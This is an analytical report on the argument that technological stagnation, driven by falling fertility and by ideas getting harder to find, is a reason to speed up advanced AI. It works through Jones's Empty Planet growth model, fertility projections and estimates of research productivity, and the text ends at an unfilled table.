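# Technological Stagnation and Declining Dynamism as Reasons to Hasten Advanced AI

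## The argument and the terms it uses

Technological stagnation is a long period in which growth in technology and in income per person stays close to zero. Some economists, philosophers and technologists argue that stagnation is itself a risk, even though it can seem safe because no new technologies arrive to cause harm. They think falling birth rates and the growing difficulty of making discoveries are pushing the world towards stagnation, and that the most likely way out is advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the research and other cognitive work that people do. Some of them conclude that delaying advanced AI is more dangerous than it seems.

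The argument starts from the claim that society keeps changing even when its technology does not, which is the easiest part to accept. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which takes its theme from the writer Lewis Anslow, illustrates this with nuclear power, where campaigners held up reactors while pressure for economic growth continued, and the result was more coal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the same idea to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that a world that forgoes very capable AI keeps losing people to disease and ageing and stays exposed to some risk of global catastrophe, so no option is free of risk. This is only a first step, because two risky options can differ enormously in how risky they are. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* also does not settle whether to speed up, favour protective technologies, or shut AI development down.

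The full argument has six premises:

1. Growth in technology and income is slowing and may stop.
2. A stagnant world is dangerous, or wastes most of what the future could hold.
3. Stagnation may be permanent.
4. Advanced AI would end it.
5. Delaying advanced AI could entrench it.
6. These costs outweigh the safety that delay would buy.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still see no need to hurry. If advanced AI would end stagnation whenever it arrived, people could delay it and use the extra time to make it safe. The matter could be urgent if delay might mean that AI never arrives, which is the subject of the fifth premise. It could also be urgent if each year of delay caused large losses, which would count against waiting even if AI were certain to arrive eventually.

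### Three conditions and three complaints

Writers use "stagnation" for different conditions. In a slowdown, income per person still grows, but more slowly than before. In stagnation proper, it hardly grows at all. In a third case, total output shrinks, though this need not make anyone poorer. For example, if population falls by 1 per cent a year while income per person holds steady, the world economy halves in about 70 years.

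Arguments can easily slip from one of these to another. In the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a world economy reduced to some fraction of its peak will innovate at no more than that fraction of its peak rate, and concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt". A reader objected under the post that this shows only a slower pace. The reader is right about that step, since an economy that shrank by half and then held steady could go on innovating at up to half the old rate. An addition to the post explains how a halt could follow. If the economy keeps shrinking exponentially, each new year's activity becomes a vanishing share of all past activity, and the stock of innovations stops growing noticeably. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the much stronger assumption that the economy never stops shrinking.

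Zero growth in income per person can also coincide with shrinking total output. In the model that the Stanford economist Charles Jones sets out in *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), population falls forever, income per person levels off somewhat above today's level, and total output shrinks along with the population. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. The people left in it are not poor, and some critics therefore dislike the term "stagnation". *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of the philosopher William MacAskill, objects that it is a misleading name for any society that does not grow. The objection is fair about the word's connotations, and this report uses it only to describe the growth rate.

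The simplest objection to stagnation is that it reduces income. A gap of one or two percentage points in annual growth is hardly noticeable in any one year, but its effect compounds. The table gives income per person as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | 2% growth | 0.5% growth | No growth | Income at 0.5% as a share of income at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 86% |
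| 50 | 2.69 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 100 | 7.24 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 23% |

If growth is 0.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, people are about half as rich after 50 years as they would have been, and less than a quarter as rich after a century. The complaint is about slower growth and does not depend on growth reaching zero.

Another complaint is that a world stuck at one level of technology may face some chance of catastrophe every year without gaining the means to reduce it. The third is that stagnation could cost humanity nearly everything it might have achieved. This carries the most weight with longtermists, who hold that effects on the very distant future should count heavily in present decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* (2025) centrally claims that a future without advanced AI is one of perpetual technological stagnation.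 It suggests that such a future might realise a ten-millionth of one per cent of humanity's potential, while a successful one might realise half. The essay argues that the gap between stagnation and extinction is small by comparison.

That comparison depends on the stagnation being perpetual. If humanity's future could last a million years, a standstill of 500 years followed by recovery would use up 0.05 per cent of it, a serious loss but far smaller than extinction. Bostrom's older essay *Astronomical Waste* uses the same reasoning to argue for caution. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* summarises it, faster progress might save billions of lives, but preventing extinction matters far more because extinction ends the whole future. A longtermist who accepts this will give up a great deal of income for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The case for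 that trade changes only if stagnation is what economists would call an absorbing state, a condition that is never left once entered.

The harm from a year's delay therefore differs considerably across the three complaints. The delay means some lost income and some exposure to danger, and one could estimate both with enough data. It causes no permanent loss unless it changes the chance that advanced AI arrives at all.

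### State risk and transition risk

The complaint about yearly danger rests on a distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Bostrom appears to have introduced in his book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a certain size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance of a hit by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, is a danger that people face once, when they pass from one condition to another. For example, a patient faces the danger of a risky operation during the surgery, not every year afterwards.

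State risks are usually expressed as a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 per cent over ten years, 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years, and it continues to rise towards certainty. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach appealed to this fact in a June 2025 talk, which Benzinga reported in *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He said that over a long enough time something is certain to drive humanity extinct, and that he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it".

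The first half of this is true of any constant hazard rate above zero, so it is almost no help in deciding timing. At a hazard of one in a million per year, extinction is still certain eventually, but a ten-year delay adds only about a one in a hundred thousand chance of it. At one in a hundred per year, the same delay adds nearly 10 per cent. Bach's conclusion may be right, but supporting it would require estimates of both the hazard rate and the danger of building AI.

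Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the two kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of death each day, and these risks add up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but the patient can expect many more years if it goes well. A more skilful surgeon might also become available later. In an invented example, the disease kills 2 per cent of such patients a year and the operation kills 10 per cent, so a patient who has surgery now has a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. If next year's surgeon would lose only 7 per cent, a patient who waits has a 91.1 per cent chance of surviving both the year and the operation, and waiting is better. If next year's surgeon would lose 9 per cent, that chance is 89.2 per cent, and it is better not to wait.

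In the argument about AI, the present world corresponds to the disease and the arrival of advanced AI to the operation. The best timing depends mainly on how fast safety work lowers the risk of the operation compared with how fast the risk from the untreated disease accumulates. The total size of either risk matters less than one might expect.

The EA Forum's entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with human inventions, though the match is imperfect. It concludes that most of the danger humanity faces comes from entering new conditions rather than remaining in old ones. But some human-made risks accumulate over time, as asteroid risk does. Each year that nuclear weapons stand ready, for example, brings another chance of their use. How dangerous a standstill would be depends heavily on how much of today's risk is of this kind.

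### Where growth comes from

The prediction that growth may stop rests largely on a simple theory: technology improves because people have ideas, and more people have more ideas. Economists write this as an idea production function, an equation that gives growth in technology from the number of people looking for ideas and the level of technology already reached. In Jones's version it reads:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

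Here A is technology, N is the number of people, and α, λ and β are constants. α only sets the scale, while the exponent λ determines how much extra people add to growth. If λ is 1, doubling the number of people doubles growth; if it is 0.75, doubling them multiplies growth by about 1.7, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β is the important one for stagnation. If β is zero, growth doesn't depend on the level of technology, and a constant number of people produce a constant rate of growth forever. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so the same people produce less growth as technology advances. With β equal to 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given population can generate. With β equal to 3, a value Jones takes from case studies by Bloom and colleagues, doubling it cuts that growth to an eighth. When β is above zero,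 then, research productivity, which is growth in technology divided by the number of researchers (adjusted for their cost), falls as technology improves.

Steady growth therefore needs an ever larger population. For the right-hand side of the equation to stay constant, N^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the population. A growing population can sustain growth indefinitely. If the population is constant, growth slows, but technology still rises without limit. For example, if β is 3 and technology is now improving by 1 per cent a year, the rate drops to 0.25 per cent after a century. Technology approaches a ceiling only if the population keeps shrinking. So in this model, ideas becoming harder to find is enough to cause a slowdown, but stagnation in the strict sense also requires a falling population.

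Because ideas cross borders, Jones takes the relevant N to be the population of all the countries that produce them, which may in time mean the whole world. MacAskill illustrates this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If the only new technologies were those invented in Switzerland, he writes, progress would be glacial, and a world with a shrinking population will eventually be in Switzerland's position.

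The philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes this passage in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) and objects that neither MacAskill nor Jones considers what would happen if a large part of the world's population had a Swiss education. This objection is reasonable for the coming decades, when many potential researchers will still lack the schooling they need, but it matters less for the long-run result. In the equation, better education works like an increase in N. It speeds up growth for a while and raises the ceiling, but a ceiling remains if the population keeps shrinking. Jones told Stanford GSB, his business school, that one highly educated person could hardly make up for a billion people.

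Schliesser has a stronger point about the status of the model. Jones wrote in an earlier version of the paper that his results "are not a forecast", and listed ways the future could differ from them. Medicine might cut mortality so far that population grows despite low fertility, or groups with many children might become most of the population. Automation and AI might also improve the production of ideas enough to keep living standards rising while the population falls. That last possibility is the fourth premise of the argument for haste. The equation helps explain why people find it attractive, since N no longer has to mean people if machines can do research. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, once held a webinar on the prospects of AI-driven growth and a shrinking population, *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. Its title included the question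 of whether to expect an "Artificial Intelligence Explosion or an Empty Planet".

Economists cannot observe A directly, so they use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, while hours worked grow by 1.5 per cent and the stock of machines and buildings by 3 per cent. Economists usually weight labour at about two thirds and capital at about one third, in line with their shares of national income. Labour then accounts for one percentage point of the growth, capital for another, and TFP growth is the remaining point. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, shifts of workers between industries and measurement errors. A fall in TFP growth is therefore evidence of slower technological progress, but it can have other causes.

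### Who argues this way

Hanson comes closest to asserting every step of the argument. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he estimates that the world will see at most about as much further innovation as a century at the familiar pace would produce, and perhaps only half that, before a pause lasting centuries. He says human-level AI could prevent the pause if it came in time, but policies to slow AI would make that harder.

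However, Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* focuses on a different remedy, raising fertility by paying parents or changing the culture of the world's elites. In it he gives human-level AI only a small chance of arriving before the pause, a view that is harder to hold now than when he wrote it. He also expects population to recover eventually through insular groups with many children, so the stagnation he predicts is long but temporary.

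MacAskill accepts part of the argument, agreeing that stagnation is a serious prospect, and Schliesser suggests that the growth models explain why AI is so prominent in MacAskill's book. But MacAskill also names AI as the key technology for locking in one set of values for an extremely long time, so he sees its arrival as a danger as well as an escape from stagnation. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* similarly ends by calling for pushing beneficial AI forward while building guardrails against the harmful kind. It argues against never building advanced AI, so a reader could accept all of it and still support a ten-year delay.

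Bostrom's paper favours speed under many of the assumptions he tries, but for reasons other than stagnation or declining dynamism. He counts the interests of people alive today, and for them the main harm from waiting is death from ageing and disease, which would be just as real if economic growth were healthy. Even so, he often recommends a brief pause between building the most capable systems and fully deploying them.

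Technologists tend to make the argument in terms of income. In an interview with The Spectator, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), the investor Peter Thiel dated a slowdown in technology to the 1970s, with computing as the main exception. He listed things he dislikes about AI, including that a few large companies may capture most of the returns, but said that if society has no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". That condition makes the case for AI depend on a lack of alternatives, and Thiel also wants looser regulation of medicines and nuclear power, which would be alternative sources of growth.

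The investor Marc Andreessen was less guarded in January 2026. According to the episode page for his podcast interview, *Marc Andreessen* on Lenny's Newsletter, he thinks AI is arriving at the perfect moment to counter demographic collapse and declining productivity. In a passage quoted in *Marc Andreessen says the real crisis isn't AI job losses*, he said that without AI "we'd be in a panic right now" about the economy, because the world would be facing depopulation. Both men invest in technology companies and stand to gain if others agree with them, which is a reason to check their premises but not to assume they are false. The demographic premise has the least historical precedent. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whom Pethokoukis quoted in August 2026, believe that humanity has never before had too few children to maintain its numbers in the long run, even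 during war or pandemic.

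## Falling fertility and what a shrinking population does to growth

The demographic premise is that the world's population will shrink and that technological growth will fade out as it does. Recent data support the first claim well, though forecasters disagree by about thirty years on when the decline will begin. The second claim rests mainly on Jones's model, which gives definite results for a given rate of population decline and set of assumptions about research.

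### Where fertility stands

The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimated it at 2.25 for the world, about one child fewer than a generation earlier. More than half of all countries had rates below 2.1. The population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Germany, Japan and Russia. Those 63 were home to 28 per cent of the world's people. The UN projected that world population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade before. As of September 2026, the 2024 edition was still the UN's latest full set of projections.

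Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

Whether world fertility has already fallen below the replacement rate depends partly on what that rate is. If 205 babies are born for every 100 girls, and 98 of those girls live to have children, women need about 2.09 children on average to replace themselves. If only 93 do, they need 2.20. The usual figure of 2.1 therefore fits rich countries. In poorer ones, sex-selective abortion and deaths among young women raise the requirement, and AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* puts the worldwide figure near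 2.2. The UN's fertility estimate of 2.25 is barely above that, and the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* reported an estimate of 2.18 for 2024, just below it. Many countries lack good birth records, so nobody can be very sure which side of 2.2 the world is on, but where fertility goes next matters more.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think fertility will keep falling because the decline is so widespread. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a component common to all countries from each country's own trend. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the common component peaked in 1978, and country trends now drive the decline. Of these trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. Fertility has also fallen most steeply in low- and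 middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the groups whose high fertility forecasters relied on to hold up the world average. AEI lists fertility rates of 1.06 in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey, all below the American rate.

The two economists find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture instead that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, an idea Fernández-Villaverde (2026) repeats in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*. Since families have whole numbers of children, modest shifts in these choices can move the average a long way. Suppose that of 100 women, 10 have no children, 20 have one, 50 have two and 20 have three, for an average of 1.8. If 15 of the mothers of two had none instead, and 10 of the mothers of three had only one, the average would be 1.3,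 even though no single family did anything unusual. The conjecture is tentative because it rests largely on ruling out alternatives, but the data on falling births do not depend on it.

### Why the projections differ

Part of the gap comes from recent births. Aris reports that 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The UN also forecast about 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the country recorded 230,000, according to Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Both forecasts were much too high, but they do not cover the whole world. The 9.3 per cent shortfall implies that the UN had projected about 18 million births for the 37 countries, roughly one in seven of the world's annual births.

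The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about the future. The United Nations assumes that fertility will rebound slightly in countries where women have fewer than two children on average, because it expects couples to find it easier in time to have the families they say they want. For one group of low-fertility countries, it assumes a gradual rise to 1.4 births per woman by 2100. It concedes that there is little historical precedent to guide such an assumption. For the 24 countries with the lowest fertility among those whose populations have peaked, it puts the chance of returning to the replacement rate of 2.1 within thirty years at between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent.

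Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect a small rebound, for a different reason. When women postpone having children, the yearly rate drops below the number of children they will eventually have, and it recovers somewhat when the postponement ends. Beyond that rebound, they expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in Northern Europe. They see nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back to 2.1. Many rich countries had rates near or below replacement between the world wars and then had a baby boom, which gives some reason to doubt any forecast of permanent decline, though those interwar rates were well above 1.

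Other forecasters fall between the two. The Week (2024) reported that University of Washington researchers expected a peak of about 9.5 billion in 2061. *We need to prepare for a shrinking world population* (South China Morning Post) cites researchers funded by the Gates Foundation, who expected world fertility to fall to 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100. According to AEI, population in the UN's low-fertility scenario peaks at about the date Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick give. The earlier peak seems to fit recent births better than the UN's central projection. Much still depends on sub-Saharan Africa, where women in many countries have four or more children and the UN has revised its expectations in both directions.

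### Population momentum

Even if world fertility is already at or below replacement, the population will go on growing for thirty to sixty years because of population momentum. Earlier generations had many children, so there are more young people than old ones, and the young have yet to become parents.

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement. Suppose a country has 300 people under 30, 200 aged 30 to 60 and 100 aged 60 to 90, for a total of 600, and that everyone has their children at around 30 and dies at 90. From now on, each generation has only 80 per cent as many children as would replace it. The 300 young people then have 240 children, and thirty years later the population is 240 + 300 + 200 = 740. It is 732 after another thirty years and 586 thirty years after that. So the population grows by almost a quarter, barely changes for a generation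 and then falls by a fifth.

The United Nations estimates that this kind of momentum will add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, or 79 per cent of the world's population growth over that period. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will keep rising until the late 2050s, from nearly 2 billion to around 2.2 billion.

Momentum can also prolong decline, because a population with fewer young people than old shrinks for decades even if fertility returns to replacement. The United Nations expects an older age structure to be the main cause of decline in 18 countries over the next thirty years. It projects that China will lose 204 million people by 2054 and more than half its population by 2100. Momentum makes the population of the next few decades fairly easy to predict, but the models of stagnation run for centuries. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-term population projections*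 that quantitative projections beyond 2100 are rare.

### From fewer people to a ceiling on income

The Empty Planet result, in which income per person levels off as population shrinks, follows from the idea production function and one further assumption. The assumption is that population falls at a constant rate η, so that after t years it is

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

where N₀ is today's population. If η is 0.01, population falls by about 1 per cent a year and is 37 per cent of its present size after a century.

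If replacement is 2.1 and generations are thirty years apart, a population shrinks at that speed when its fertility rate is about 1.55, close to the 1.59 forecast for the world in 2100. At a worldwide rate of 1.2, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect for Latin America, the population would shrink by nearly 2 per cent a year.

It is easiest to begin with the case where ideas do not get harder to find, so that β is zero. Growth in technology is then proportional to population. If it is g₀ today, after t years it is g₀ × e^(−ηt), and it shrinks in step with the population. To find out how far technology rises in total, one adds up this growth over all future years. The sum is finite and equals g₀/η. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling:

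final A / present A = e^(g₀/η)

Jones takes both g₀ and η to be 1 per cent. The exponent is then 1, so technology levels off at e (about 2.7) times its present level. He treats income per person as proportional to technology, so it also levels off at about 2.7 times today's level.

When ideas do get harder to find, the same steps apply to a different quantity. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A^β leaves α × N^λ on the right and, on the left, the yearly increase in A^β, divided by β. So it is A^β, instead of the logarithm of A, that rises by an amount proportional to research effort each year. Adding up the increases gives

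(final A / present A)^β = 1 + β × g₀ / (λ × η)

and the ceiling is the β-th root of the right-hand side. Jones uses two pairs of values from case studies of research productivity. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the right-hand side is 4, and its cube root is 1.59. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, it is 3.67, and its square root is 1.91. Income per person therefore ends about 60 to 90 per cent above today's level. The estimate of β thus matters a great deal to how poor the Empty Planet would be.

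The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year does one unit of research this year, it does 0.99 units next year, 0.98 the year after, and so on. The whole series adds up to 100, so the population will only ever do as much research as it would in a century at today's size. If ideas stay as easy to find as now, that research yields a century of 1 per cent growth, which gives the factor of 2.7. With β = 3, it yields total growth of only 59 per cent.

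Geruso and Spears (2023) make a similar point about people. If the whole world had the United States' fertility rate of 1.66, each generation would be about four fifths the size of the last, and there would be fewer than 30 billion births in the rest of human history. A finite number of future people will have a finite number of ideas. But the calculation assumes that the decline continues indefinitely. If population settled at a constant size, however small, or recovered, perhaps through groups with many children, there would be no such limit.

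### How quickly growth fades

Jones also calculates how long technology takes to get halfway to its ceiling. His article gives 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find and around 250 years if they do not. His formula produces those figures when population falls by 0.5 per cent a year, not by the 1 per cent in the example. At 1 per cent, it gives about 49 years for β = 3, 73 years for β = 2 and 97 years for β = 0. These times are shorter because a faster decline lowers the ceiling, so technology gets halfway to it sooner.

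Growth does not collapse in either case. With β = 3, it falls from 1 per cent a year to 0.28 per cent after fifty years and 0.13 per cent after a century. The slowdown would happen over several generations, and income would keep rising.

Most of the slowdown in the first fifty years comes from ideas getting harder to find rather than from the shrinking population. If population stayed constant and β were 3, growth would still fall to 0.40 per cent after fifty years. That fall is about five sixths of the drop in the example. Population decline becomes the larger influence only later, when it puts a ceiling on what would otherwise keep rising very slowly.

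The table compares objections to the model, counting growth as close to zero once it falls to 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, income takes about 700 years to double. All the rows use Jones's formula with λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 1 per cent and an eventual population decline of 1 per cent a year.

| Case | Years until growth falls below 0.1% | Final income per person (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
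| Population falls from now on | 118 | 1.59 |
| Population is steady for 30 years, then falls | 128 | 1.70 |
| Population is steady for 60 years, then falls | 141 | 1.80 |
| Researchers double at once, then fall with population | 131 | 1.91 |
| Researchers quadruple over 70 years, then fall with population | 179 | 2.61 |
| The number of researchers never falls | 300 | no ceiling |

The second and third rows roughly represent the two dates of peak population. They leave out growth before the peak, which would raise the figures slightly. A thirty-year gap between the peaks shifts the onset of near-zero growth by only about thirteen years and changes final income by about 6 per cent. The UN's dispute with Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick matters for pensions and schools, but it makes little difference to the theory of stagnation.

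Jones counts the population of the countries that produce new ideas, which may also peak earlier than the world's. Many of these countries are already shrinking or will soon depend on immigration to keep growing. Even in the United States, where the population grew by roughly 1 per cent a year from the 1970s to the Great Recession, the excess of births over deaths fell below a million in 2019 for the first time in decades (Kearney and Levine 2022).

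### More researchers from fewer people

In Jones's model everyone produces ideas while they work. In reality only a small share of people do research, and that share could rise. To keep the number of researchers constant while the population falls by 1 per cent a year, the share would have to rise by 1 per cent a year, doubling every seventy years. If one person in 200 did research today, the share could grow at that rate for 300 years before reaching one in ten. Any argument that uses the Empty Planet result to show that stagnation is near needs to account for this.

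Even so, a constant number of researchers would not preserve today's growth. If β were 3, growth would drop below 0.1 per cent after 300 years (last row of the table). Moving a rising share of people into research can postpone that point by up to about 180 years, but only if the shift continues for centuries.

The share of people working in research might also fall. Jones discusses a 2017 model by Sasaki and Hoshida in which people leave research as the population declines, until technology stops improving. He also notes the economist Paul Romer's point that a small population offers inventors a small market and so little reward. Governments could make up for weak markets by funding research, but their tax base would be shrinking.

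The number of researchers can also grow because more countries join in. Many talented people in India, China and Africa have lacked the schooling or laboratories to work at the frontier. If the number of people in research-producing countries quadrupled over the next seventy years as these places caught up, then fell with world population, the table shows that growth would stay above 0.1 per cent for 179 years instead of 118, and final income would be 2.6 times today's instead of 1.6. That delay in reaching the ceiling, about sixty years, is the longest among the objections with a plausible timetable.

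So many new researchers may not appear. At current fertility, China will never fully replace the people it already has past school age, and India's neighbours and much of Latin America are on the same path. Birth rates have fallen furthest in poorer countries, which shrinks the pool of potential researchers. Africa's pool will last longest. But poorer countries can keep raising their people's schooling for decades before it reaches the levels of rich countries.

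The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) sets out the view, held by several economists, that a population's health and education matter more for innovation than its size does. It also presents the economist Oded Galor's argument that falling fertility combined with rising education can make people more prosperous in the long run, because parents with fewer children invest more in each.

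If better schooling made the average person twice as productive at research, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of researchers, and final income would be 1.91 times today's instead of 1.59. But if the improvement came all at once, it would delay the date when growth falls below 0.1 per cent by only 13 years, because the extra research would use up the easier ideas sooner and leave harder ones for later researchers. When β is 3, no one-time increase in research effort, however large, could push that date beyond about 147 years. If ideas did not get harder to find, doubling research effort would delay that date by 69 years.

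Education would have to go on improving without limit to postpone the ceiling indefinitely. In a footnote, Jones supposes that people build skill partly from the skill they already have. If the returns to existing skill diminish at all, the average person's skill levels off, and if they increase, it explodes. Skill grows steadily only on the exact boundary between the two. For quality to make up for quantity forever, sixteen years of schooling would have to produce better researchers in each generation, improving at a constant rate, even though each child starts from nothing. Jones knows of no evidence in data on individuals that returns to schooling or experience rise in this way. He also cites the suggestion that people in cities produce more ideas, so continued movement to cities could delay the ceiling, but only until nearly everyone lives in a city.

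### Ageing and invention

A shrinking population is also an older one, and might invent less for that reason. The United Nations expects people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s. If people do their most original work when young, Jones's formula is too optimistic, because it counts every person equally.

The size of this effect depends on how ageing changes the number of people in their most inventive years. If everyone lives to 80 and the population has been changing at a steady rate for a long time, the shares of each age group are as follows.

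| Age group | Population growing 1% a year | Population shrinking 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 40% | 23% |
| 25 to 44 | 26% | 23% |
| 45 to 64 | 21% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 13% | 25% |

In a shrinking population, the share of old people is much larger, mostly because the share of children is smaller. The share of people aged 25 to 44 hardly changes. Even in the extreme case where this group produced every new idea, ideas per head would be only about a tenth lower than in a growing population, which is equivalent to roughly ten years of population decline. In the calculation with β = 3, growth would then fall below 0.1 per cent about three years sooner. Because people over 45 also have ideas, the actual effect is smaller.

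The share of people aged 25 to 44 falls further when population declines faster. At a fertility rate of 1, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect for East Asia, population would eventually shrink by about 2.5 per cent a year. People aged 25 to 44 would then make up 19 per cent of the total, about a quarter less than in the growing population. This loss is still small compared with the decline in the number of people.

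These figures leave out the effects ageing might have through institutions. The Week noted that the richest economies now have about three people of working age for everyone over 65 and will have fewer than two by 2050. Pensions and health care may then crowd out public spending on research, or older firms and voters may resist new methods. Jones cites several papers that attribute much of the fall in the number of new American firms to slower growth in the labour force. If ageing slows invention a great deal, it probably does so through institutions rather than because fifty-year-olds have fewer ideas than thirty-year-olds.

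Low growth in an ageing country is also weak evidence that innovation has slowed, because ageing lowers output per adult even when workers are as productive as before. If the number of working-age people for each person over 65 falls from three to two, their share of the adult population falls from 75 to 67 per cent. With productivity per worker unchanged, output per adult then falls by 11 per cent, which over 25 years takes nearly half a percentage point off annual growth. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, therefore argue that economists should use output per person aged 15 to 64 when comparing advanced economies. AEI attributes most of the differences in growth among these countries over the past 35 years to demography.

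A single shrinking country cannot test the Empty Planet result either, because it can adopt ideas from other countries. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* reports that Japan's population has been falling for 15 years and China's for four, and points out that income per person can rise in such countries if productivity grows fast enough. The ceiling applies when the whole group of countries that produce ideas is shrinking, which has not happened yet.

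### More capital, land and clean air for each person

When a population falls, those who remain inherit its buildings, machines and land. This could make them richer without any new ideas. In Sasaki and Hoshida's model, capital and income per person grow forever as the population shrinks. Jones replies that this result depends on assuming that capital never wears out. If it does, capital per person keeps growing only when population falls faster than capital decays. Population falls by perhaps 1 per cent a year, while capital loses 3 to 5 per cent of its value or more, so capital wears out too fast for this growth to continue.

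Slower population growth still brings a one-time gain in income per person. Suppose people save a constant share of income, capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year, technology grows by 1 per cent a year and capital receives a third of national income. If population growth then goes from plus 1 per cent to minus 1 per cent a year, the standard growth model implies that income per person ends about 18 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. That is worth about 17 years of growth at 1 per cent, but it raises the ceiling on income per person without removing it.

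Land and minerals do not wear out in the same way, so each person's share of them would grow indefinitely as the population shrinks. Jones doubts that this would help much, and asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe on an earth full of resources would have an extremely high income. More land is of little use to people who already have plenty and lack the knowledge to do more with it.

The environment may be a better argument for a smaller population. The IMF lists less pollution, deforestation and climate change among the possible benefits of population decline. For climate change, though, lower fertility now would mostly take effect too late, because momentum keeps the population growing through the decades in which most emissions cuts must happen. *Is Less Really More?*, by Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, finds that the extra warming from any plausible change in fertility is small compared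 with the effect of population on shared ideas. After allowing for the possibility that people will eventually remove more carbon from the air than they emit, the paper could not determine whether a larger population would make the world warmer or cooler.

Jones's result may be too hopeful in one respect, because he assumes that people never lose knowledge. He notes that if knowledge decayed at any constant rate while population shrank, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. Historians know of civilisations that lost important techniques as they declined. The economist Michael Kremer noted that the people of Tasmania had fewer technologies after thousands of years of isolation than before, although he doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole. Modern storage makes these losses less likely, but people must still be able to use the stored knowledge,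 and a semiconductor plant needs a great many specialists.

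## Whether research is becoming less productive

When the population shrinks, the ceiling on income depends heavily on β, the exponent that sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones's lowest ceiling uses a β of 3, which comes from one influential paper. Economists with access to confidential records on American firms have since disputed what that paper shows.

### Measuring research by the growth it produces

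In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones (of the Empty Planet model) and colleagues measure research productivity, or growth per researcher, in a range of industries, products and firms. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of a skilled worker. A company that spends $20 million on research in a year when a skilled worker earns $100,000 counts as having 200 researchers, whether the money goes to salaries or equipment.

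The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Each researcher therefore contributes about an eighteenth as much growth, a fall of roughly 7 per cent a year.

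Farming shows the same pattern, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Yields of the main American crops rose by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s and TFP growth has roughly halved. The paper puts the resulting fall in research productivity at about 41-fold.

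When growth is steady, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. The table shows β calculated this way for chips and crops, along with Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

| Case | Growth of the technology | Rise in research effort | β |
|---|---|---|---|
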